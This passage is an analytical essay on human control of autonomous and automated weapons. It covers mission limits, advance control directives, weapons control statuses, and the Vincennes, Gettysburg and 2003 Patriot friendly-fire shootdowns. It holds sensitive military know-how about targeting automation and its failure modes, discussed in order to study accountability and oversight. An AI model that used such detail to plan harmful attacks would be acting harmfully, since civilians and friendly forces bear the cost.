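Searching a smaller area improves the ratio of wrongful to rightful attacks only if the commander knows roughly where the tanks are. If the tanks are spread as evenly as the civilian traffic, searching a fifth of the ground finds a fifth of the tanks, and the ratio stays the same. Shortening the mission can work better. If the tanks stay put and the munitions can cover the whole area in an hour, the last three hours add 30 civilian vehicles and no tanks.

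The commander knows the area and duration exactly, because he sets them. He can estimate the density of vehicles from recent drone video and their turnover from road traffic, although a market day would throw off both estimates. The 1% error rate comes from tests that others ran, and he can do little to check it.

The calculation also assumes that the munitions see each vehicle once and are equally likely to mistake any of them. The second assumption is the more dangerous. Suppose the software never mistakes a car for a tank but mistakes one tractor in five, and tractors made up 5% of the vehicles in the tests, so the average error rate was 1%. At harvest time, when half the vehicles in the fields are tractors, the error rate rises to 10%. The expected number of wrongful attacks rises from 0.4 to 4 in the long search and from 0.02 to 0.2 in the short one. The testers may know that the software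 mistakes tractors, and the brigade commander may know that it is harvest time, but somebody has to combine the two facts before launch.

### The case for control fixed in advance

Wood argues that limits like these can give a commander enough control even if nobody watches the weapon after launch. He is answering the view that "meaningful human control", a phrase introduced by Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36, requires human control over each individual attack. Wood calls this requirement a disguised ban because it would rule out anti-missile systems that forces have used for decades, and perhaps any weapon that scatters several warheads over an area.

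Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the policy loop, in which people define the rules a weapon follows, and the firing loop, in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks control over the policy loop is enough if the user understands the weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do. Suppose a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square and launches a weapon that can do it. Each attack then follows from his decision, much as it would if he laid anti-tank mines or fired long-range artillery. Wood calls such a weapon "will-extending".

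He contrasts it with "will-offloading" systems. His main example is software that recommends targets, because automation bias can lead people to defer to the software even when they approve every strike. On this view, the target-ranking program at brigade headquarters could leave people with less control than a munition that has no link.

Wood assumes that users act in good faith and know the weapon's weaknesses, and he excludes weapons that learn in the field. He also denies that his argument is a positive case for using autonomous weapons.

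Wood argues persuasively that control need not be simultaneous with the attack, but he sets a low bar for what counts as control. In his view, a man who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of his gun and is exercising it criminally. A commander who had his munitions search 50 square km at harvest time, knowing that their software confuses tractors with tanks, would also be in control of them. Wood's argument therefore helps to establish who is responsible for an attack, but not how tight the limits should have been.

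### Advance control directives

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposed that a commander sign an advance control directive, a formal document recording decisions made beforehand, for periods when humans cannot usefully intervene. A cyber defence may act too fast for them, for example, and an underwater drone crossing empty ocean may do so little that its supervisors stop paying attention. Devitt took the idea from medicine, where patients can sign an advance care directive stating which treatments to give or withhold once they can no longer decide.

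Before signing, the commander would work through possible situations in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. They would slow fast decisions down and speed slow ones up until a person could follow them, then write down what the machine should do in each case. Devitt suggests nine kinds of content:

1. the machine's capabilities and vulnerabilities;
2. the terrain, weather and other conditions in which it can work;
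3. the authorised types of mission and their parameters;
4. the legal obligations and other rules of governance;
5. the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk;
6. who is responsible for which functions, including soldiers nearby who may have to intervene;
7. safety procedures;
8. arrangements for recovering a damaged machine;
9. records for a later review.

Devitt, unlike Wood, discusses rank. The officer who prepares and signs the directive would need to know the machine intimately. As a tentative general rule, each higher commander would have to understand the directives issued below him, at least in summary, and accept ultimate responsibility for deployment. This is fairly close to subsidiarity, because the person who knows the weapon writes the directive and the superior can object. But a division commander with 40 directives to review may read the summaries quickly, which could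 weaken that check.

Devitt also thinks that a commander who received only partial information could not be fully responsible for what he signed. If the testers had left out the problem with tractors, his signature would mean much less. Having a named commander sign therefore doesn't remove the need for honest test results.

The medical precedent is discouraging, as Devitt acknowledges. She reports much evidence that advance care directives have little connection with the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and nobody can discuss every combination of illness and treatment beforehand. She replies that engineers can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that it will not change its mind about the agreement. Restricting its functions helps, but its obedience does not, because a machine can follow a directive perfectly in a situation that nobody foresaw when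 writing it. Devitt herself cites the battle of Goose Green in 1982, where a detailed phased plan nearly led the British to disaster.

Directives therefore look most useful for narrow tasks in well-understood settings. Devitt's less controversial examples include robots that help rescue trapped miners and torpedoes sent to disable a ship.

### Giving a machine the commander's intent

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) use Devitt's phrase for a looser arrangement. The commander would use mission command, with the machine as a subordinate, instead of writing instructions for each foreseeable situation. The machine could even split up its mission and delegate the parts to other machines. G8 would allow this only within the initial framework.

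Someone first has to put the commander's intent (his purpose, desired end state and limits) into a form that software can process. Hepworth and colleagues suggest using Onto4MAT, an ontology (a formal vocabulary of concepts and their relations), to represent the decisions, roles, effects, constraints and justifications in an order. They also describe JSwarm, a compact language for guiding swarms, with a structure inspired by Jingulu, an Australian Aboriginal language. They regard JSwarm as an initial way to translate military orders into something a computer can act on.

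In one fictional example, an uncrewed ground vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital. It offers the commander three routes, and he picks one that is partly under trees. He tells it to put concealment above speed and to report if its exposure to detection rises above normal. If a change of route adds more than 5% to the travel time, the vehicle must notify him and make a recommendation. Software might represent the order as a destination, a ranking of two aims, and two thresholds.

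The vehicle raises more dust than expected, so it slows down, which adds 2–3% to the journey. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and a detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, which does not get through, and takes the detour at once. The commander learns of the detour when the vehicle is partway along it, and he approves. Hepworth and colleagues present this as the kind of initiative a good human subordinate would show.

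A weapon that left its framework in the same way would breach G6 and G7, because no one would have validated a new framework first. The French guidelines do not cover an unarmed ambulance, and there is a good reason to treat it differently. A commander who disliked the ambulance's detour could have ordered it to turn back, but he cannot undo the harm to passengers if a munition flies beyond its search area and destroys a bus.

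The example also shows that an order can seem clear and still be ambiguous. Taken literally, the commander asked only for notice and a recommendation above 5%, yet Hepworth and colleagues treat the 7% detour as something that needed his approval. A lieutenant could have asked which he meant before setting off, but with software, somebody has to notice the ambiguity while encoding the order.

There is little evidence yet that the model would work. Robert Bunker had earlier answered "yes and no" to whether commander's intent and mission orders could each apply to machines. Hepworth and colleagues changed both answers to "yes", relying heavily on their fictional mission. They accept that mutual trust cannot apply, because the machine cannot trust its commander. They also note that researchers measure only the human side of shared understanding, often with questionnaires, and have not settled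 how to define or measure the machine's side.

A more cautious version would let the commander's intent guide how the munition moves, but set fixed limits on its use of force. The brigade's munition could choose its height, speed and route to stay hidden, but could not enlarge its search area or add a type of target. This would allow some useful initiative and still comply with the French guidelines.

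### When the situation changes after launch

A framework that is right at launch can be wrong an hour later. The International Committee of the Red Cross gives an example in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). A civilian bus becomes a military target while an army uses it to carry troops, but it returns to purely civilian use before the weapon strikes. A sensor may not detect the change. SIPRI therefore argues that a technical target profile is not enough on its own, and that decisions at earlier stages cannot replace control measures at the point of use.

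Wood replies that circumstances can change even while a bullet is in the air, and that nobody ever fully controls outcomes. This is true, but a bullet is usually in the air for a second or two, while the munitions in the calculation can spend up to four hours searching. Wood himself expects longer distances and delays to require more extensive precautions, so the disagreement is about whether precautions before launch can make up for hours without a human decision.

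The ICRC would reduce the problem by restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and military radars. These are much less likely than a bus to have become civilian by the time of the strike. In August 2026 the ICRC objected that the UN draft no longer contained this restriction. Under the restriction, the brigade could use autonomous weapons against tanks but not against civilian lorries that the enemy had borrowed. It would not protect a tank crew trying to surrender, or a family walking past the tank.

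In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025), of the US National Defense University, propose that commanders define the mission's parameters and ethical boundaries while supervisors in the field keep a live link to the weapon and can override or halt it. They accept that this may cause delay but think it leads to better judgment. Live supervision is the most direct way to respond to changing circumstances, but it depends on a link that the enemy will try to jam. Some governments also oppose making live control a general requirement. In a UN transcript from September 2026, Türkiye says the draft should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

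A commander could also make the permission to attack expire. If civilian traffic changes every hour, two-hour-old drone video is poor evidence of who is on the road now. He might allow the munition to attack for 15 minutes after a person last checked the area, and have it break off unless someone checks again and renews the permission. If the enemy jammed the link, nobody could renew the permission, and the enemy's tanks would escape attack. That risk may not be justified over an empty plain, where a longer period would make sense. In air defence even 15 minutes is far too long, so commanders adjust the limits during the operation, for example through the weapons control status.

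## Settings that can be changed during operations in air and naval defence

Air-defence crews work under limits that commanders can change while a raid is approaching. In American forces, the joint force commander, who runs the whole campaign, approves the rules of engagement and appoints an area air defence commander, usually the officer in charge of the air component. According to the manual *U.S. Army Air and Missile Defense Operations* (U.S. Army, 2020), Army officers keep command of the Army's missile batteries, but the area air defence commander controls their fire. A colonel responsible for defending a port with batteries he leads and positions can therefore need an airman's permission to fire them.

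### Hold, tight and free

The weapons control status sets how sure a crew must be of a target before firing. It has three values:

- Under weapons hold, units may fire only in self-defence or when a proper higher authority orders it.
- Under weapons tight, the normal status, they may fire only at targets identified as hostile under the current rules of engagement.
- Under weapons free, they may fire at any target they have not positively identified as friendly.

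A crew may shoot down an unidentified aircraft under weapons free but not under weapons tight.

All three settings leave the right of self-defence intact, although the U.S. Air Force cautions that this right may not extend to defending others. Under hold, a battery could shoot down a missile aimed at its own launchers, but it might not be allowed to shoot down one heading for a nearby fuel depot, depending on its instructions for the operation.

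The area air defence commander declares a status for a particular area and time, or delegates this power to a subordinate commander. He can also limit the status to one kind of weapon or aircraft, so a force might be weapons free against low-flying drones and weapons tight against everything else. Commanders below him can generally only tighten the status, and a battery commander cannot declare weapons free for himself.

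A weapons control status is separate from an air defence warning, which only indicates how likely an attack is. White means improbable, yellow means probable, and red means imminent or under way. Crews go to their posts on a red warning but get no wider permission to fire.

The Army took its definitions from the joint manual on air and missile threats. The Pentagon reissued that manual in April 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*, so some details may have changed.

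### Who may authorise a shot

A crew whose target meets the status may still have to ask before firing. The level of control fixes who holds engagement authority, which can be anyone from the area air defence commander down to the leader of a single team. It can differ for ballistic missiles, drones, aeroplanes and helicopters. The method of control, which the Army calls a mode, fixes how the crew gets permission:

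- Under centralised control, a higher level must authorise each engagement. This gives friendly aircraft the most protection.
- Under decentralised control, crews engage targets themselves while a higher level watches. It steps in only by exception, for instance to stop two batteries firing at the same missile.
- Under autonomous operation, a unit has lost all voice, data and chat contact with its headquarters. Its commander takes full responsibility and follows the last rules and status he received.

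Here, an "autonomous" battery is one that is cut off from its headquarters, with people still in charge of it. The term can apply even when the crew aims the gun by hand, and it does not apply to a battery whose software picks targets if that battery is in full contact with its headquarters.

The area air defence commander normally sets the level and method of control within the rules of engagement, depending on the quality of communications and what both sides have in the air. Autonomous operation begins without an order when the communications links fail.

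Some weapons must fire too soon to wait for a chain of approvals, since a mortar shell would land before a headquarters could answer. The U.S. Army's guns against rockets and mortar shells and its Avenger vehicles, which carry short-range missiles, generally work outside that chain. The Army delegates their engagements to the lowest level that the rules allow, which is a form of subsidiarity. As an air battle intensifies, a commander may also give Avenger team leaders authority to engage other air threats.

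A superior can also intervene over a single target with a fire control order. "Cease fire" stops a unit from starting another shot at the target, but lets missiles already in the air continue. "Hold fire" is an emergency order that also requires the crew to stop missiles in flight if that is technically possible. Patriot and THAAD missile batteries also have "engage hold", which lets an officer who has doubts about one target block automatic fire at it while the system stays in automatic mode for the rest.

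Commanders announce the initial status in the area air defence plan and other written orders, then send changes by voice or data link. An air defence artillery fire control officer sits with whoever holds engagement authority and passes decisions to the batteries. The Army requires the information received to match the information sent. A headquarters can check this by having each battery repeat the new status, the area and the time.

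A battery that misses a change from tight to free will let some drones through, but missing the change back to tight is more dangerous because the battery may then shoot down returning friendly aircraft. An end time in the original order reduces this danger, since the battery reverts to tight without another message.

### A raid from tight to free

Suppose an enemy sends 25 drones and cruise missiles towards a port at night. Weeks earlier, the joint force commander approved rules that allow weapons free over a strip of sea outside the port. The area air defence commander put the whole theatre under weapons tight and centralised control, but let the sector air defence commander responsible for this stretch of coast loosen both settings over the strip.

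The radars show 30 tracks, and the first missiles are four minutes away. Crews have identified 20 tracks as hostile and four as friendly fighters, which are flying high above the strip. The other six are unidentified.

An officer at the sector headquarters needs 15 seconds to authorise each engagement, so in four minutes he can authorise only 16 against 20 identified enemy weapons. The sector commander therefore changes to decentralised control but keeps the weapons control status at tight. Four batteries can now deal with five targets each, and at the same speed their crews make all 20 decisions in 75 seconds.

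This removes the queue, but the six tracks are still unidentified. The sector commander asks the airspace controllers whether any friendly aircraft are flying below 1,000 metres over the strip, and they report none. He declares weapons free in that airspace for ten minutes. The battery commanders repeat the order back and share out the targets. Each crew then only has to check that its track is not known to be friendly.

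The controllers are wrong, however. Five of the unidentified tracks are drones, but the sixth is a friendly jet descending to land with a broken transponder, the device that answers identification signals.

| Tracks | Number | May crews fire under tight? | May crews fire under free? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified as hostile | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Unidentified enemy drones | 5 | No | Yes |
| Unidentified friendly jet | 1 | No | Yes |
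| Identified as friendly | 4 | No | No |

If a crew shoots down the jet, it will have followed its orders, and the sector commander will have made a reasonable decision given what he knew. Referring the decision to the area air defence commander would have helped only if that commander had better information about the jet.

Suppose also that one battery loses all its links two minutes after the change. Its commander is autonomous and keeps the last status he received. If the sector commander learns of the jet at the fifth minute and orders weapons tight again, that battery will not receive the order and will remain weapons free until the ten minutes are up.

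### Aegis, Phalanx and command by negation

On a warship, much of this hierarchy works in one room. Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, connects the ship's radar, computers and missiles. Crews prepare engagement rules in advance, called doctrine statements, that define a threat by criteria such as speed, height, distance, heading and identification. The captain approves these rules and decides when to activate them.

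He also chooses how much the ship does by itself. In manual operation, people take each step towards a launch. In intermediate settings, the software prepares the engagement and a person orders the shot. In the fully automatic setting, Aegis fires at any track that fits the active rules unless someone stops it. CNAS explains that forces designed such modes for raids too large for human operators to handle, and that crews can quickly take back control. That ability matters most when friendly aircraft are in the airspace the ship defends.

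Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun with its own radar, is a ship's last defence against missiles. In manual mode, it tracks the threat and recommends firing, and an operator presses the button. In automatic mode, it fires without waiting for the operator, who can still order it to hold. The captain, or an officer the captain has authorised, switches the gun to automatic, usually because he expects an attack that would leave no time for an operator to press the button.

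With an automatic setting, the captain judges a set of conditions in advance instead of each track as it appears. At noon, when all his own aircraft are on deck, he may approve a rule for fast, low tracks coming from the enemy coast. By evening, his jets may be returning low from the same direction. The rule would still apply, so he or his watch officers would have to remember to turn it off.

At levels above the captain, the US Navy relies on command by negation, which RealClearHistory's *Battlefield Lessons From Early American Navy* (2019) presents as the Navy's counterpart to mission command. A subordinate acts on his own judgment and keeps his superior informed, and the superior intervenes only to stop or change an action. In a carrier strike group, the admiral usually puts one cruiser's captain in charge of air defence for all the ships. The captain doesn't have to ask before firing,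 but the admiral can overrule him.

Under command by negation, the captain can take a superior's silence as consent to fire, whereas under centralised control the crew must wait for authorisation. This saves time, but it works as supervision only if the superior is watching, understands what he sees and objects quickly enough.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. People made the decisions at every step. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* recounts that one team in the ship's command centre was trying to sink the boats while others tracked the aircraft.

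The crew had some reason to expect a fighter. Iran had moved three F-14s to Bandar Abbas, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, and American officers thought Iran might have adapted them to attack ships. Another cruiser had warned off two Iranian aircraft the day before.

The Navy's investigators, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that much of what the Pentagon first announced about the flight was wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares the two accounts:

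| | First announcement | Investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | More than 500 mph | 400 to 475 mph |
| Height | 7,000 to 9,000 feet, diving | 10,000 feet, climbing |
| Route | Outside the usual air corridor | Inside the corridor |

The investigators concluded that Aegis itself had worked well. Its data showed that the aircraft was climbing, but people in the command centre reported that it was descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that investigators faulted one officer for passing information to Captain Will Rogers without checking it properly. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Rogers never got the clear evidence he wanted that the aircraft was not joining the battle.

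Rogers told his superior, the commander of the regional task force, that he intended to fire, and the commander agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. His superior was relying on the same mistaken report, so he could not correct the error. The way people on the ship handled the information was much more at fault than the level at which the decision was made.

A stricter weapons control status would probably not have saved the airliner either. Tight allows a crew to fire at a target it has identified as hostile, even if the identification is wrong. Hold allows fire in self-defence, and Rogers believed he was defending his ship.

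Crowe judged that Rogers had acted reasonably in the circumstances. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) records that the Pentagon withdrew an administrative censure that Central Command had reported. Robert Work's CNAS paper attributes the shootdown to cognitive overload among the ship's commanders and suggests that better software for combining data might have prevented it. This is plausible, but the ship already had the correct altitude, so software would have helped only by making people notice it.

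### USS Gettysburg

Thirty-six years later, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18 jets that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The ships were in the Red Sea, where they had been fighting off missiles and drones from Yemen's Houthi movement. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* cites a US official as saying that the carrier group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones on the night of 21–22 December 2024. The Gettysburg's crew mistook the jets for more cruise missiles.

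The first missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind another jet, whose crew had considered ejecting. The Gettysburg tracked a third jet but did not fire at it. Nobody was seriously hurt.

Much of the equipment that should have identified the jets was working badly. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks and failed for about three hours that evening. The ship's identification friend or foe system, which sends queries to aircraft transponders, also had repeated faults. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the people on watch did not know it was failing. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and a radar aircraft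 overhead was having problems too.

People on the cruiser believed that every friendly aircraft had landed. Earlier that night, the air wing had reassigned some strike jets to air defence, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges. His crew had not helped plan the night's attack on the Houthis, and the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group.

The Gettysburg error in 2024 was roughly the opposite of the Vincennes error in 1988, when the crew reported something that contradicted a working system. Investigators criticised people throughout the Gettysburg's chain of command for relying too heavily on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). A force that responded to the Vincennes case only by teaching crews to trust their displays could make an error like the Gettysburg's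 more likely.

The Navy still held Hodges responsible. Its investigators found his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to him, and the Navy removed him from command in January 2025. The investigators also found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, as Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports. The shootdown therefore happened partly because information did not reach the person who needed it.

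The level at which the decision was made mattered more here than on the Vincennes. The Gettysburg had deployed as the strike group's air and missile defence commander, according to the U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025). The same captain therefore supervised air defence for the whole group and commanded the ship that fired, so a mistake in his command centre affected both roles. The only check above him was the admiral and his staff.

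That staff received better information almost at once. At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, the strike group's lawyer saw friendly markings on a track that others had called a cruise missile, and somebody said on the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times quotes the investigators' finding that the officer running the group's watch did not negate the engagement, or order anyone to hold or cease fire, for almost five minutes. Some calls to cease fire went out, but people on the cruiser ignored or did not hear them.

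The investigators thought the admiral should have stopped the second shot. Retired Navy captain Bradley Martin, now at the RAND Corporation, told Task & Purpose that superiors are obliged to override orders that could be wrong or dangerous. But the Gettysburg fired both missiles within about a minute, so the admiral had very little time to understand the first shot and prevent the next. A hold-fire order might have stopped the second missile in flight, if the ship had a way to do so. The rest of the five minutes mattered mainly for the third jet.

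Centralised control could have saved the jets, because the cruiser would have needed permission from the admiral's staff to fire. It would also have slowed the defence against real cruise missiles earlier that night. Requiring permission only while jets were landing, or only while the identification system was unreliable, would have slowed the defence less. Somebody on the ship would first have had to report the identification fault.

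A senior officer told TWZ that the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and found that the identification problem affected other kinds of ship as well. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted some blame, writing that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the strike group from its poor equipment and limited proficiency. Although much too far away to judge a radar track, he was well placed to ask whether this cruiser should have been running the group's air defence that week.

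### Whether the settings suit autonomous weapons

The American Mind's *Machines Under Command* argues that the settings hold, tight and free can be applied directly to autonomous weapons. A weapon hunting warships in the Taiwan Strait could operate under tight or free, because its targets would be large, plainly military and far from most civilian traffic. The same weapon in central Tehran would be under hold, and a human would have to authorise each attack. The essay recommends that the Pentagon make this official doctrine and allow the loosest settings only where targets are easy to distinguish. One advantage would be that a named commander is responsible for each setting.

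The proposal expresses the French committee's idea of control by context in terms that troops already know. It would also let a division adjust control of the brigade's loitering munitions during a battle without rewriting every limit. But air defence commanders have used these settings in conditions where they usually face fewer civilians and clearer targets than a brigade does.

The two shootdowns show that this difference is easy to exaggerate. The Vincennes killed 290 civilians over water, in the kind of setting the essay treats as simple. The U.S. Army calls distinguishing friendly, neutral and hostile objects in the air a highly complex task, partly because both sides may fly the same aircraft. Ballistic missiles are easier to identify because few other objects follow the same path.

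Air defenders have tools that land forces lack. Most aircraft carry transponders, many follow agreed routes, and controllers can often clear a block of sky. A brigade cannot impose similar controls on everyone on the ground. The closest match to the easy case may be the US Navy's CAPTOR mine of 1979, which CNAS describes. It lay on the deep seabed and used acoustic sensors to target submarines but not surface ships, and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were.

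Weapons free is much more dangerous on land. It permits fire at anything not positively identified as friendly, and a civilian vehicle is neither hostile nor registered as friendly. In the earlier example of munitions searching farmland for four hours, the software encountered 40 civilian vehicles and wrongly attacked 0.4 of them on average. Under a literal weapons-free setting, all 40 would be eligible targets unless another rule excluded them. Attacks on civilians would still be illegal, but without such a rule the software would not prevent them. A land force would have to redefine weapons free, perhaps as permission to attack anything that fits a military target profile with a lower level of certainty.

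The meaning of hold also changes. A battery under hold may defend itself because it has a crew to protect. If a cheap munition could attack whatever threatened it, hold would allow it to fire at a soldier trying to shoot it down. The sensible rule would exclude self-defence and let the munition be destroyed. The munition would then attack only targets a person had approved, which would make it semi-autonomous under the American definition.

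Lost communications are a further problem, because a munition that loses its link keeps its last setting and has nobody on board to question it. When an air-defence battery loses contact with higher command and becomes autonomous, its commander can still look at the sky, question the last order and decline to fire. An expiring permission, like the one discussed earlier under mission limits, would reduce the danger by returning the munition to hold, but a ship under missile attack could not safely accept that default.

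Whether weapons tight is a good compromise depends entirely on who identifies the targets. In air defence, a commander with identification authority decides what counts as hostile, at least for longer-range systems. If a munition's software makes that decision, weapons tight amounts to an order to attack whatever the software classifies as a tank, and its safety depends on the software's error rate. American Patriot crews had a similar problem in 2003, when their system classified friendly aircraft as enemy missiles.

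## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the changes that followed

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar. Commanders had tightened control over the launchers after the loss of the Tornado, and that precaution contributed to the loss of the F/A-18.

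### How a battery fired

Patriot is the U.S. Army's ground-based defence against aircraft and shorter-range ballistic missiles. Its software classifies each object on the radar by its flight path and other signs, such as a missing transponder reply. In 2003, two people in a van ran each battery in combat. A tactical director in the battalion's command centre coordinated several batteries, and the Air Force had operational control of the battalion.

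Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s to intercept a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s.

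So much automation made sense for Safeguard, because a country under nuclear attack would accept very high risks. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in airspace it shares with friendly aircraft, and its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence a decision. The Army at first told crews not to use that mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, Iraqi Scud missiles left too little time for people to carry out each step, so crews switched to automatic. After the war, the Army was confident in the automatic mode and kept relying on it, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

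### The Tornado

The Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait just before midnight GMT on 22 March (early on 23 March local time). According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry, the aircraft was beginning its descent at about 18,000 feet when a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw it displayed with the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight at them. The crew queried its transponder, got no reply and fired.

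The rules of engagement let a battery shoot at such a missile in self-defence, so the crew did not need anyone's permission. A stricter weapons control status would not have changed that. The board did not specify which mode the battery was in, but Hawley attributes both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode.

The crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The board called this autonomous operation, although the U.S. Army uses that term only for units that have lost all contact. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly.

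The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure, and the crew got no cockpit warning of it. The Patriot battery had also not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used, perhaps because its poor communications links made them hard to obtain. The board thought the missing codes made the accident more likely, though having them would not have helped if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

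The crew also inherited overly broad criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles. These were based on the many types available worldwide, so a descending Tornado could meet them. The board wanted criteria based on what Iraq was known to have. Intelligence staff and engineers could have worked these out before the war, but two people in a van could hardly have done so during an engagement.

Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The board put it at about one minute, and thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than 10 seconds. The two counts may start at different moments, such as when the track first appeared and when the software called for a shot, but neither source explains the difference. The difference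 matters because the crew might have been able to call the battalion within a minute, even through a relay, but not within 10 seconds.

According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, and blamed the Tornado's transponder. The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the transponder. Five others concerned Patriot's criteria, rules, training, communications and identification procedures.

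### The F-16

On 24 March, the pilot of an American F-16 believed that a ground radar had targeted his aircraft, and he fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the Patriot system had mistakenly tracked the fighter. At the time, the Associated Press (2003) could not establish whether an identification failure was responsible.

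The Patriot did not fire, so its mode and the crew's authority mattered less than in the two shootdowns. The pilot was in much the same position as the crew who had shot down the Tornado. He saw what looked like an immediate threat to himself and had a weapon ready.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, Patriot units began putting their launchers on standby. According to Hawley, commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before the system could engage. They left the software in automatic mode, so it could still prepare an engagement quickly, but no missile could launch until someone made a launcher ready.

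| | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | Nothing fires | Fires if an operator authorises the shot |
| Automatic mode | Nothing fires | Fires at a qualifying target unless an operator stops it |

While the launchers were on standby, automatic and semi-automatic mode had the same result, so an officer at battalion could easily forget which one a battery was using. In semi-automatic mode, an order to make the launchers ready only prepared them to fire, but in automatic mode it amounted to an order to fire.

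On 2 April, two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk were near Karbala, about 50 miles from Baghdad. Hawley recounts that the Patriot system registered a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but he either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Near the expected target, the interceptor switched on its seeker, found no missile and homed in on an F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

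Central Command gave a different account in its public summary. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading for it and the unit it was defending. Each report reinforced the others. The summary did not explain how operators had confused a jet with a much faster missile, but Hawley's false track would explain it.

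The Washington Post reported that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a rewritten news report from NBC News Clone, quotes the summary as saying that the centre ordered the battery to "launch status" and violated the procedures for doing so. That wording fits Hawley's version better, since an order about a launcher's status is not obviously an order to fire.

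| | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Software's classification | Anti-radiation missile | Ballistic missile |
| Mode | Not specified by the British board | Automatic, with launchers on standby until the order |
| Who could decide to fire | The battery's crew, in self-defence | In practice, the battalion's command centre |
| Contact with battalion | By radio through another battery | Close enough to exchange reports and orders |
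| Time to decide | About a minute, or under 10 seconds | No published figure |

The inquiries also disagreed about blame. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not terminated the engagement after launch. Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. Both accounts can be true if somebody rejected the board's recommendation. Hawley thought the director did not deserve a reprimand and suspected that the recommendation reflected hindsight. White's father said that less than 10 seconds passed between his son seeing the launches and the missiles destroying the jet, which would have left the director very little time to realise his mistake and stop the missiles.

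### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defence secretary, examined Patriot's performance throughout the invasion. Its full report is classified, but in the public summary it judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, with eight successes and one probable success.

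The panel also counted some 41,000 coalition sorties and about 60 Patriot batteries. If every battery could have seen every flight, there would have been almost 2.5 million chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. The two shootdowns amount to about one per 20,000 sorties. But Hawley counts 11 engagements by American batteries, nine of missiles and two of friendly aircraft, so 18% of their engagements were against their own side.

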